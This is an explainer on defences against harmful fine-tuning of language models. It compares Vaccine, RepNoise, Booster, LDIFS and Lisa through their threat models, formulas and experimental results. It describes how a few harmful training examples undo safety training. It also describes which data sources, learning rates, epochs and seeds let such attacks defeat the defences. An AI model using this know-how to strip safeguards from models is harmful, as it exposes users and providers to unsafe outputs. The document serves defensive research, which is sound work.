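# Defences against harmful fine-tuning before and during user training: how they compare as harmful data rises

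## Harmful fine-tuning and the two points at which a provider can act

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-trained language model on data that includes harmful requests with compliant answers. It makes the model comply with harmful requests, including requests that were not in the data. The risk falls mainly on companies that let customers adapt a model with their own examples. A few harmful examples in an upload, whether deliberate or accidental, can undo the model's safety training.

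A provider can act at two points. Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster make the model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning during the provider's own safety training, before customers can fine-tune it. LDIFS and Lisa instead constrain the customer's training run. Much of the evidence on both approaches comes from one group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which developed Vaccine, Booster and Lisa.

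### Fine-tuning, safety training and LoRA

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the probability of each possible next word given the text so far. Pre-training sets these weights using an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adjusts them for a narrower purpose.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies pairs of inputs and desired answers. For each pair, the training algorithm computes a loss, −log P(answer | input), which is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability and close to zero when that probability is close to 1. The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of each shift, and one full pass over the data is called an epoch. The loss doesn't measure whether an answer is good, so if the desired answers include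 instructions for stealing a car, training makes the model more likely to produce them.

Safety training, or alignment, can use this same supervised procedure, with harmful requests as the inputs and safe answers as the targets. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training, but the experiments described below use supervised training. In these experiments, harmful fine-tuning therefore uses the same type of requests as the safety training it undoes, and only the answers differ.

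Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so most of this work uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, so the model computes with W + BA. Training changes only B, a tall, narrow matrix, and A, a short, wide one, which together are called an adapter. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights, a typical matrix measures 4,096 by 4,096 and holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A company with many customers can serve them all with one copy of the large model and a small adapter for each. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* announced a preview of this arrangement in October 2026.

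### The fine-tuning service and its threat model

In a fine-tuning service, the provider first aligns a pre-trained model. A customer then uploads examples of their task, and the provider trains the aligned model on them. The provider hosts the resulting model on its own servers, where the customer sends it requests.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes how a customer chooses a Gemini model, uploads a file of examples (Google recommends at least 100 to 500) and presses a button to start the job. The customer may also set the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning rate multiplier, though Google advises leaving these alone on a first attempt. When the job finishes, the customer can test the tuned model at its own address.

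Among the large providers, the market in late 2026 is uneven:

- Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning of Gemini, along with tuning from preferences and by reinforcement learning.
- Amazon's cloud division listed its own Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several of Meta's Llama 3 models as open to customer training in July 2026, in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.
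- OpenAI is closing its self-serve version. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and from January 6, 2027 no customer will be able to start a job.
- Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, planned as of June 2026 to let existing customers go on fine-tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027.

OpenAI's service was the standard example in the research literature, so its closure dates some of the framing. The business itself continues elsewhere.

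*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the usual account of what users and providers can do in such a service. In its threat model, the user controls only the uploaded data. The provider controls the training algorithm and its settings, and may filter or alter the data. It holds a set of harmful requests with safe answers, for alignment, and often a second set with harmful answers, for building defences. The second set must not overlap with the attacker's data, because the test would then not show whether the defence works against attacks it wasn't built on.

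Google's service does not quite fit this setup, because customers can raise the epoch count and the learning rate. This gives them some control over how much harmful training the model undergoes, as well as over the data. Experiments that fix these settings at values a prudent provider would choose may therefore overstate how well a defence works.

In this threat model, some users upload harmful examples on purpose. The survey suggests they do this to frame the provider, which is responsible for the model's output because it hosts the model. Users who simply want help with something harmful might upload the same data. Other users collect harmful examples by accident and fail to screen them out. Huang and colleagues think the accidental case is more common.

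Harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, which the survey treats as the special case in which the harmful share is zero. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that purely benign examples could compromise the alignment of instruction-tuned models. But the effect depends on the data. When Huang and colleagues trained a model for longer and longer on sentiment examples alone, its safety hardly changed, whereas longer training on purely harmful examples made it substantially less safe.

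### Measuring the damage

Three quantities recur in nearly every experiment. Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 examples to train a model for sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The upload contains 900 correctly labelled sentences and 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The harmful ratio, p, is the harmful fraction of the upload, here 0.1. After training, the provider gives the model new harmful requests and runs a classifier over its answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers the classifier marks as unsafe, so lower is better. Fine-tune accuracy is the percentage of test examples from the legitimate task that the model gets right.

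*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this case on Llama-2-7B with no defence, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning for both the safety training and the user's data. The model reached 95.07% accuracy on the user's task, but its harmful score was 44.7.

The harmful examples in these experiments come from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. BeaverTails also supplies the safe answers for alignment, and the classifier that produces the harmful score comes from the same team. Because the safety training, the attack and the test all use one style of question, the results give little evidence about other kinds of harmful request. The classifier also labels 7.71% of harmful material as harmless.

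Four datasets stand in for the customer's legitimate task:

- SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.
- AGNEWS consists of news items to sort into four topics.
- GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics word problems.
- AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions, with another language model judging the answers.

SST-2 is the workhorse, and also the easiest of the four, with answers one word long.

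In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues used 5,000 examples and varied the proportion that were harmful. They started from the version of Llama-2-7B that Meta had not safety-trained and aligned it on safe BeaverTails answers with a LoRA adapter. They then merged that adapter into the weights and trained a second one on the user's data for 20 epochs. For comparison, they used the same user data to fine-tune a model that had never been safety-trained.

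| Harmful ratio | Harmful score, aligned model | Harmful score, never-aligned model | Fine-tune accuracy, aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 24.1 | 95.30 |
| 0.05 | 49.1 | 54.9 | 95.30 |
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 94.95 |
| 0.2 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 95.76 |
| 0.3 | 53.6 | 53.5 | 95.30 |

Most of the damage comes from the first 5% of harmful data, which adds 14.5 points to the harmful score (rounded up to "over 15%" in the paper's text). Going from 5% to 30% adds only 4.5 more, and by then the aligned model is no safer than the one that never had safety training. An undefended model's score is already close to its ceiling at p = 0.1 and rises little after that, so at higher ratios a defence has to keep the score well below that level.

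Accuracy stays within a percentage point of 95% throughout, and in a further set of runs it was still 93.8% when four in five examples were harmful. This is probably because the remaining fifth of the 5,000 examples still includes 1,000 SST-2 sentences, which is about enough to learn the task. A provider that checks only accuracy on the customer's task will not notice anything wrong.

The number of examples also affects the harmful score. At p = 0.1 the score was 44.7 with 1,000 examples and 51.0 with 2,000, then levelled off. A larger upload at the same ratio contains more harmful examples and leads to more training steps on them, and a table that varies only p can't separate these effects from the effect of the ratio.

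The problem extends beyond film reviews and Llama. With a tenth of the data harmful, an undefended Mistral-7B, an open model of similar size, reached harmful scores of 51.2 on SST-2, 52.4 on AGNEWS, 46.9 on GSM8K and 38.5 on AlpacaEval.

Two oddities in the figures make the harmful score hard to interpret. After training on clean data, the aligned model still gave unsafe answers to about a third of harmful requests, too many for a commercial product, while the never-aligned model scored lower, at 24.1. This is probably because a never-aligned model trained only on one-word sentiment labels answers harmful requests with text too useless to flag. If so, a low score can mean either that the model refuses or that its output is incoherent. The undefended model also scored 51.6 in one table and 46.2 in another under what appear to be identical settings, so gaps of two or three points between methods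 deserve little weight, and comparisons across tables deserve less.

### Who controls each stage

A provider can defend a model before the user's training or during it. An alignment-stage defence changes the provider's own safety training. The provider does this once and every customer's model inherits the result, but training on the user's data then proceeds as usual, so the only protection is what the weights already contain. A fine-tuning-stage defence changes the training procedure that runs on the user's data. It applies at every training step, but the provider must control the job and repeat the defence for each new one. A third option is to repair the model after the user's training, before it goes into service.

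Li and colleagues make much the same division, into phases before, during and after tuning, but they define the attacker more broadly. They include both people who can only upload data and people who can read and modify the weights directly, as anyone can after downloading an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights). Such a user picks the data, the loss, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and can leave out any protective term that the developer recommends. The developer controls only the alignment stage. For Llama or Mistral, then, an alignment-stage defence is the only one of the two that could constrain a hostile user, however well Lisa or LDIFS might perform on a hosted service.

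Some services now fall between hosted and open. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a product that trains open-weight models on the company's hardware while the customer writes the training loop and the loss function. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a similar arrangement. These companies run the machines and could inspect the data or refuse a job, but they don't set the training objective, which is what a fine-tuning-stage defence modifies. To impose such a defence, they would have to override the customer's loss function, and control over that function is a large part of what they sell.

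Different companies can also control the two stages. When a customer fine-tunes Llama 3.3 through Amazon, Amazon runs the job on a model that Meta safety-trained. Meta could have hardened the model and Amazon could constrain the training, but neither can do both. Amazon's constraint would help with careless customers, but a determined one can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

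## How Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster harden a model before release

An alignment-stage defence has to prepare a model for later training on data the provider hasn't seen. Its design therefore depends on a theory of what harmful fine-tuning changes inside a model. Vaccine focuses on shifts in the model's internal activations, RepNoise on the knowledge of harmful text that survives ordinary safety training, and Booster on how quickly a model learns from harmful examples.

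The three methods share some basic concepts. A language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, which the papers also call embeddings or representations. A forward pass runs text through the stack and computes the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise if a given weight or activation rose slightly. Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per step, then moves the weights opposite to the gradient. In the formulas, ‖v‖ is the length of a list of numbers v, defined as the square root of the sum of their squares.

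### Vaccine: safe answers under disturbed activations

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) compared a model's activations on alignment data before and after user training. When the user's data contained more harmful examples, the activations moved further and the model became worse at reproducing the safe answers. They concluded that this movement, which they call harmful embedding drift, probably caused the decline.

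Suppose part of a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the output for the same input changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. The extra term ΔWx is the drift. Vaccine adds artificial drift during safety training so that the model learns to give safe answers despite it.

Vaccine needs only alignment data, meaning harmful requests paired with safe answers. The provider doesn't need harmful answers or samples of what customers will upload, so Vaccine is the least demanding of the three methods.

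Vaccine's objective is a contest between a disturbance and the weights:

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε)

Here w stands for the weights and N for the number of alignment examples. Each xᵢ is a harmful request, yᵢ is its safe answer, and L is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss. The symbol ε stands for the set of disturbances that the algorithm adds to the layers' outputs, one per layer, and ρ limits their combined length. The inner maximisation finds the disturbances that most increase the loss on the safe answers, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model still gives those answers.

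Finding the exact worst disturbance would be a large optimisation problem at every training step, so Huang and colleagues use an approximation. For a small disturbance, the loss changes by about Σ εₗ·gₗ, where gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's activations. Among all disturbances of length ρ, the one that points along the gradient raises this sum the most:

εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients joined together. Take a toy model with two layers and one activation in each, and suppose the gradients are 3 and 4, so that ‖g‖ = 5. With ρ = 2, the disturbances are 1.2 and 1.6, and the estimated rise in the loss is 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. No other disturbance of length 2 gives a higher estimate. The more sensitive layer receives the larger disturbance.

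Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of alignment examples.
2. Make a forward and a backward pass without any disturbance, to get the gradient with respect to each layer's activations.
3. Scale these gradients to a total length of ρ. This gives the disturbances.
4. Make a second forward pass on the same examples, adding each disturbance to its layer's output, and a second backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the weights.
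5. Update the weights with this second gradient and throw the disturbances away.

The released model keeps the weights that have adapted to the disturbances, but not the disturbances themselves. Two older techniques have the same two-pass form. The fast gradient sign method disturbs a model's inputs, such as image pixels, and sharpness-aware minimisation disturbs its weights.

The direction of the disturbance matters as well as its size. When Huang and colleagues replaced the calculated disturbance with random noise of variance 0.005, the harmful score after user training was 56.0 and accuracy on SST-2 was 73.8%. The calculated disturbance with ρ = 2 did better on both, at 49.0 and 93.6%. Much stronger noise reduced the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two labels.

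Vaccine's protection strengthens gradually as ρ rises. Values of 1 or less had no visible effect, with harmful scores between 54.4 and 56.8, compared with 55.2 for ordinary alignment. Raising ρ to 2, 5 and 10 lowered the score to 49.0, 46.2 and 44.2, while accuracy fell from about 94% to 93.6%, 92.8% and 89.0%. Choosing a slightly wrong ρ therefore worsens the results by a few points, which is much milder than the effect of a bad setting in RepNoise or Booster. But even at the largest value, the model still gave unsafe answers to 44% of harmful requests.

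Vaccine was less effective when alignment and the customer's fine-tuning shared one LoRA adapter. In Huang and colleagues' tests on SST-2, using a shared adapter instead of separate ones raised Vaccine's harmful score from 48.9 to 55.2 and cut its lead over ordinary alignment from 6.8 points to 3.0.

Disturbing every layer may work less well than disturbing only some. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) disturbed the model's first layers and varied how many. The harmful score was 14.60 with about 20 layers disturbed and 23.75 with all 32. Their variant, T-Vaccine, picks a few layers at random for each step, favouring those with large gradients on harmful data, and freezes the rest. Computing those gradients requires harmful answers, so T-Vaccine loses Vaccine's main convenience, which is that it doesn't need them.

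Vaccine works only if the customer's training disturbs the activations by no more than ρ, but this limit applies only while the provider trains the model. The customer's training can move the activations any distance. Vaccine also estimates the disturbance from a single gradient, so thousands of real training steps may move the activations in directions the model was not trained to resist.

### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

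In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) addressed a harder case, in which the attacker has the weights and the developer can no longer intervene. They wanted a model that resists harmful training, even on harmful examples it hasn't seen, while keeping its ordinary abilities and still learning harmless tasks. They took earlier research to suggest that safety training mostly suppresses harmful knowledge or routes around it. If so, the knowledge remains in the activations and a short training run can bring it back, so they designed RepNoise to remove it.

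The RepNoise paper defines the removal of harmful information using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Here X is a harmful text and Z is the activations it produces. If the activations looked like the same random noise whatever the text, they would reveal nothing about it, and the mutual information I(X; Z) would be zero. Later layers of the model could then not produce an answer that depended on the text.

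Rosati and colleagues also offer a theorem that minimising I(X; Z) minimises the probability that training will lead from the released weights to harmful ones. The derivation leaves out the randomness of training and a term for how training paths spread or converge, which they concede might play a major role. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

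RepNoise requires both a harmful answer and a safe one for each harmful question. For their main model, the researchers used 10,000 of these pairs, with questions and harmful answers from BeaverTails. Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had safety-trained, wrote refusals as the safe answers, and a classifier checked them. The researchers applied RepNoise to this same chat model.

The objective has three parts:

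ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

- ℓ_stability is the loss on the safe answers. Minimising it preserves the model's existing good behaviour.
- ℓ_ascent is the loss on the harmful answers. The minus sign makes training raise this loss, so that harmful answers become less likely.
- ℓ_noise is the distance between the model's activations on harmful answers and Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

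The weights α and β set the strength of the noise and ascent terms. The paper's pseudocode swaps the two letters, and its sensitivity tests appear to follow the pseudocode, so anyone reusing the published settings should check which term each letter refers to.

The natural measure for ℓ_noise would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. But it requires a formula for each distribution, and for the activations the researchers have only samples. They therefore use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples through the similarity between their points:

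MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(n, n′)] − 2E[k(z, n)]

Here z and z′ are activations, n and n′ are samples of noise, and E means the average over pairs. The Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²) equals 1 when two points coincide and approaches 0 when they are far apart relative to the width σ. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. When the two distributions are identical, these terms cancel and the distance is zero.

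Suppose σ = 1, every activation is 0, and the noise samples are split evenly between −1 and +1. The two sets have the same mean, but MMD² is 1 + 0.57 − 1.21, or about 0.35. If the activations are also split evenly between −1 and +1, each of the three averages becomes 0.57 and the distance falls to zero. MMD therefore reflects differences in the shape of the distributions as well as in their means. It is also differentiable, so a training algorithm can reduce it step by step. RepNoise uses several kernels at once.

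Researchers had used maximum mean discrepancy as a training penalty before RepNoise. Rustamov (2019), in *Closed-form Expressions for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Applications to Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, derived formulas for the Gaussian-kernel version of this distance between a given distribution and standard Gaussian noise. In principle, such a formula removes the need to draw noise samples, although RepNoise draws them.

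One training step of RepNoise goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of pairs and mark the words that the safe and harmful versions share, which are mainly the question.
2. Compute the loss on the safe answers.
3. Run the harmful texts through the model and record the activations at every layer, leaving out the shared words.
4. At each layer, feed the activations straight into the model's output stage, as if that layer were the last, and compute the loss on the harmful answer.
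5. At each layer, draw Gaussian noise and compute its MMD from the activations.
6. Average both quantities over the layers, take the logarithm of the averaged harmful loss, combine the three parts and update the weights.

Leaving out the shared words preserves the model's ability to process harmful questions, which it needs in order to refuse them. The harmful loss can grow without limit, so the logarithm keeps the ascent term from outweighing the others.

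Rosati and colleagues tested parts of the design by removing them and attacking the model with 10,000 harmful examples. They measured harmfulness as the average score, from 0 to 1, that a classifier gives to the label "harmful", which isn't the same as the harmful score. After the attack, the complete method scored 0.12 and the undefended model 0.73. The score was 0.71 without the noise term and 0.74 without the ascent term, which raises the loss on harmful answers. Against a weaker attack, with 1,000 examples and a lower learning rate, the score stayed at 0.08 when the noise term was removed. So a defence that lacks the noise term can look sound under light testing but fail against a stronger attack.

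The researchers attribute this to the depth of the weight changes. When they trained a model to raise the harmful loss without adding noise, its weights changed mostly in the last layers, whereas RepNoise changed the weights more evenly across layers. They argue that a defence concentrated in the last layers leaves the earlier layers' harmful activations intact, so an attacker needs to repair only the last layers.

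They tested the idea by holding some layers fixed while they applied the defence. For an attack with 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵, the scores were:

| Layers held fixed during the defence | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.72 |
| No defence at all | 0.73 |

The defence evidently needs the early and middle layers, though one result fits this explanation less well. Freezing only the last layer made no difference against smaller attacks, but it left the model open to an attack with 10,000 examples, with a score of 0.67.

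It is less clear that RepNoise removes much information. Rosati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from the activations whether an answer was harmful. With the settings that gave the strongest defence, its average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original model. The activations are clearly not pure noise, although detecting harmful text is different from generating it. Each layer adds its output to a running total that flows through the model. RepNoise applies its noise term to that output before the addition, which may partly explain the result, because the running total can still carry information about the text.

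RepNoise is also sensitive to how it is set up. The next table gives the score after the same strong attack (10,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵) when the researchers changed one setting of the defence at a time.

| Setting of the defence | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|
| Chosen settings | 0.12 |
| Noise weight 0.01 instead of 0.001 | 0.38 |
| Noise weight 0.0001 | 0.75 |
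| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 |
| Two epochs instead of one | 0.78 |
| 2,500 pairs instead of 10,000 | 0.68 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |

Doubling the learning rate or training for one more epoch removed all protection. The seed result is more worrying, because a random seed only fixes things like the order of the examples, which gives a developer no basis for choosing one. A third seed, 17, also failed in this test, yet elsewhere in the paper the researchers describe it as withstanding even stronger attacks. Good settings don't carry over between models either. The noise weight that worked for Llama-2-7B-chat was 0.001, while the smaller Qwen models needed 0.25 and a learning rate 50 times higher. A developer would have to search for new settings for each model and attack every candidate to see whether the protection holds.

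RepNoise relies on the attacker's data resembling the developer's. When Rosati and colleagues withheld whole categories of harm, such as violence or invasion of privacy, from the defence and then attacked with them, it still worked, and no score exceeded 0.14. But those categories all came from one dataset, BeaverTails. An attack with 100 examples built on HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions, scored 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with BeaverTails examples. Extending the defence with 230 other HEX-PHI examples lowered the score to 0.01. A developer can therefore cover a new kind of data once it has samples, but it has to anticipate that kind before an attacker uses it.

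RepNoise also depends on the model's existing safety training. Applied to the version of Llama-2-7B without Meta's safety training, it cut the harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08. But after an attack with 1,000 examples at the middle learning rate, the score was 0.69, hardly better than the undefended model's 0.73. The Georgia Tech group usually starts from models without safety training, so its later comparisons may put RepNoise at a disadvantage.

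### Booster: slowing the first harmful step

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls a training step on harmful examples a harmful perturbation. Such a step lowers the model's loss on those examples and on other harmful examples, which is why a few harmful examples can affect how the model responds to requests that were not in the upload. Booster simulates a harmful step during safety training and penalises the model according to how far the harmful loss drops.

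The provider needs alignment data and a separate dataset of harmful requests with compliant answers. Huang and colleagues used 5,000 examples of each. The two sets don't have to match question by question, so they are easier to collect than the data for RepNoise. The provider's harmful examples, like the attacker's, came from BeaverTails.

Booster chooses the weights w that minimise

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

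- f(w) is the alignment loss, the average loss on the safe answers.
- h(w) is the harmful loss, the average loss on the harmful answers.
- ∇h(w) is the gradient of the harmful loss. Dividing it by its own length ‖∇h(w)‖ keeps its direction and makes its length 1.
- α is the size of the simulated step.
- λ is the strength of the penalty.

The expression w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖ gives the weights after one step of length α in the direction that reduces the harmful loss fastest. The square brackets therefore contain the drop in harmful loss from that step. If h falls from 2.0 to 1.5 and λ = 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If later training changes the weights so that a step of the same length lowers h only from 2.0 to 1.9, the penalty falls to 0.5.

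For a small step, the harmful loss drops by roughly α‖∇h(w)‖, the step size times the steepness of the loss. Booster therefore trains the model towards weights that give safe answers and sit on a flat part of the harmful loss, where harmful training makes slow progress at first. The penalty depends on the size of the drop and not on the height of the loss, so the penalty is the same for a drop from 4.0 to 3.5 as for one from 2.0 to 1.5.

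TAR, another defence from 2024, takes roughly the approach of making the harmful loss as high as possible after the simulated attack. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar term, training became unstable. The harmful loss grew out of control, and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt. Booster avoids this by penalising the drop in harmful loss, because pushing the loss ever higher does not in itself reduce that penalty.

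Minimising the objective requires its gradient, and one part of that is expensive. Write w′ for the weights after the simulated step. Changing w changes w′ directly, and it also changes the direction of the step. Accounting for the change of direction involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the harmful loss, which is costly to compute with for a large model. Huang and colleagues leave this second-order term out. Huang (2025), in *Booster*, a set of conference slides, describes the shortcut as treating the troublesome factor as 1. The update becomes

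w ← w − η[∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w′))]

where η is the learning rate. The omission costs little if α is small. A small change in a vector of fixed length is always at right angles to the vector, so turning the simulated step slightly has almost no effect on how far the harmful loss falls. The error shrinks with the square of α, while the part of the gradient that remains shrinks only in proportion to α.

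Each step needs three gradients:

1. Compute ∇f(w) on a batch of alignment examples.
2. Compute ∇h(w) on a batch of harmful examples.
3. Move the weights temporarily to w′ and compute the gradient on the same harmful examples again, which gives ∇h(w′).

The algorithm then returns to w, combines the three gradients and makes the actual update.

Suppose the model in the earlier example has a single weight. With α = 0.1, a drop of 0.5 means an average slope of 5. Say the slope is 6 at w and 4 at w′. The penalty adds 5 × (6 − 4) = 10 to the gradient, so training pushes the weight down, towards the gentler slope. The harmful loss here is also lower in that direction, so the penalty on its own makes harmful answers slightly more likely, and the alignment term has to keep the answers safe. A similar effect may explain why Booster's aligned model begins the customer's training with a lower harmful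 loss than an ordinarily aligned one, which Huang and colleagues describe as strange.

Booster's results depend heavily on its settings. The researchers varied three of them on Llama-2-7B, using 1,000 user examples, 10% of them harmful. By default, they used λ = 5 and α = 0.1.

| Setting | Harmful score at each value |
|---|---|
| Penalty strength λ | 0: 27.0; 1: 26.0; 5: 8.3; 10: 6.0; 20: 5.2; 50: 23.4; 100: 77.2 |
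| Step size α | 0: 31.8; 0.01: 4.7; 0.1: 8.3; 0.5: 72.4; 1: 78.0 |
| Number of harmful examples | 5: 65.9; 10: 61.0; 20: 54.0; 50: 5.1; 100: 2.3; 500: 5.0; 5,000: 4.0 |

λ works best between about 5 and 20. Below that range the defence has no effect, and far above it the penalty probably outweighs the alignment loss. α causes problems when it is too large. A step of 0.5 gave a harmful score of 72.4, far worse than having no defence. A step that long no longer resembles a real training step, and it may also make training unstable.

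Booster's score changes most abruptly with the number of harmful examples the provider uses, falling from 54.0 with 20 examples to 5.1 with 50 (lower is better). Fifty examples are easy to collect, but a provider with only 20 would do better without Booster, since an undefended model scored about 30 in these experiments.

Accuracy on the customer's task again gives no warning: it was 93.6% at λ = 100 and 93.8% with 20 harmful examples.

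The scores also vary between runs. Setting λ or α to 0 turns Booster into ordinary alignment, so the scores should match the undefended baseline's 33.7, but they were 27.0 and 31.8. Standard Booster scored 8.3 in most tables and 4.0 in the test of harmful examples. The failures in the table are too large for this variation to explain.

Booster also needs plenty of alignment data. In a side experiment, its harmful score rose from 8.3 with 5,000 alignment examples to 26.6 with 500, while Vaccine's rose from 28.3 to 60.2. Huang and colleagues also combined the two methods by applying Vaccine's disturbances to the alignment loss and keeping Booster's penalty. The combination scored 23.8, slightly better than Booster's 26.6.

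Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best λ and α differ between customer tasks. A provider has to set both before it knows what data customers will bring, and must then serve all of them with the same model. The researchers used the same settings for all four of their tasks, which makes the comparison fair, but they chose those settings on a testbed where the kind of attack was known.

Booster's largest assumption is that flattening the harmful loss around the released weights, as measured by a single step, will protect the model throughout a customer's fine-tuning run. In these experiments, a run takes 2,000 steps (1,000 examples in batches of 10, for 20 epochs). Each step on harmful data moves the weights further from the flattened region, and the objective does not limit how steep the loss is beyond it.

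### What each method protects

Hardening has side effects on the model that every customer receives. Huang and colleagues tested versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B on the GSM8K mathematics problems before any user training. The ordinarily aligned version solved 13.8%, Booster's 13.4%, RepNoise's 12.8% and Vaccine's 9.5%. In the RepNoise experiments, the defended model lost at most two percentage points on general benchmarks and learned new harmless tasks as well as the original did. But it became more cautious, fully answering 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%.

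The three methods protect different things. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with Vaccine and Booster, showed that models hardened in advance could still learn harmful behaviour within a few fine-tuning steps.

| Method | Data it needs besides safe answers | What the training protects |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | None | Safe answers, while the activations shift by no more than the bound ρ |
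| RepNoise | A harmful answer to each question that has a safe one | The activations present at training time, which it pushes towards noise on harmful text |
| Booster | A separate set of harmful answers, at least 50 in the tests | The harmful loss, against one simulated step of size α |

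## How LDIFS and Lisa constrain the user's training run

During the customer's training run, LDIFS and Lisa both penalise movement away from a reference model. LDIFS measures this movement in the model's activations, while Lisa measures it in the weights. Lisa also retrains the model on safe answers for part of the run.

### LDIFS: keeping activations close to the original model's

LDIFS began as a remedy for forgetting in models that link images and text. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to match images with captions. When they fine-tuned CLIP on a narrow task, such as classifying satellite photographs, it improved at that task but got worse at recognising other things, such as traffic signs. They called this concept forgetting.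 To measure it, they froze the part of the model that processes images and trained a simple classifier on its output for a different dataset. They did this before and after fine-tuning and compared the accuracy.

An existing method, L2SP, reduced the forgetting by penalising the squared distance between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones. But distance between weights is an indirect measure of how a model behaves. A large change to a weight can have almost no effect if the activation it multiplies is nearly always zero, while a small change elsewhere can alter the output. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore penalised changes in the activations, which they call features. LDIFS stands for "ℓ₂ distance in feature space", where ℓ₂ distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers.

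The loss is

L(w) = L_task(w) + λ · (1/N) Σ ‖Φ(xᵢ; w) − Φ(xᵢ; w₀)‖²

- L_task is the ordinary loss on the fine-tuning task.
- w is the current set of weights, and w₀ is the original set, which stays fixed.
- Φ(xᵢ; w) is the list of activations that the model with weights w produces for input xᵢ.
- N is the number of inputs, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the original model's features for some input are (1.0, 2.0) and the current model's are (1.3, 1.6). The squared distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so with λ = 10 this input contributes a penalty of 2.5. The penalty is zero when training starts and grows as the features move away from their original values.

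The list Φ contains activations from several layers spaced evenly through the network. When Mukhoti and colleagues used only the last layer, the method preserved much less of the model's earlier ability.

The full version of LDIFS worked well on images. Ordinary fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers lowered CLIP's accuracy on eight other datasets by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The drop was 2.1 points with L2SP and 0.3 with LDIFS. Accuracy on the house numbers was only slightly lower with LDIFS than with ordinary fine-tuning, at 97.0% compared with 97.5%.

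The inputs xᵢ in the penalty are the fine-tuning examples, so LDIFS needs no other data. In the CLIP experiments, a penalty computed only on satellite images also kept the features close to the original ones on photographs of animals, vehicles and traffic signs.

### LDIFS on harmful data

Mukhoti and colleagues left language models to future work, and *SLDR* (2026), a paper on another defence, describes LDIFS as relevant to harmful fine-tuning but not designed for it. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) adapted LDIFS as a baseline for their own method, which repairs a model after user training. In their version, the reference w₀ is the safety-trained model, and the inputs are the user's examples, including any harmful ones. They reasoned that if the activations on harmful examples stay close to the safety-trained model's, the user's training can't properly teach the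 harmful behaviour.

On a harmful example, the two parts of the LDIFS loss conflict. The task loss falls when the model gives the compliant answer a higher probability, while the penalty falls when the model's activations match those of the aligned model on the same text. As the aligned model processes the request, its activations would normally lead to a refusal, so the penalty protects the activations behind refusal. The penalty's effect on the answer is less clear, because the aligned model's activations on a harmful answer are not the ones it would have while writing a safe answer, and LDIFS never trains on safe answers.

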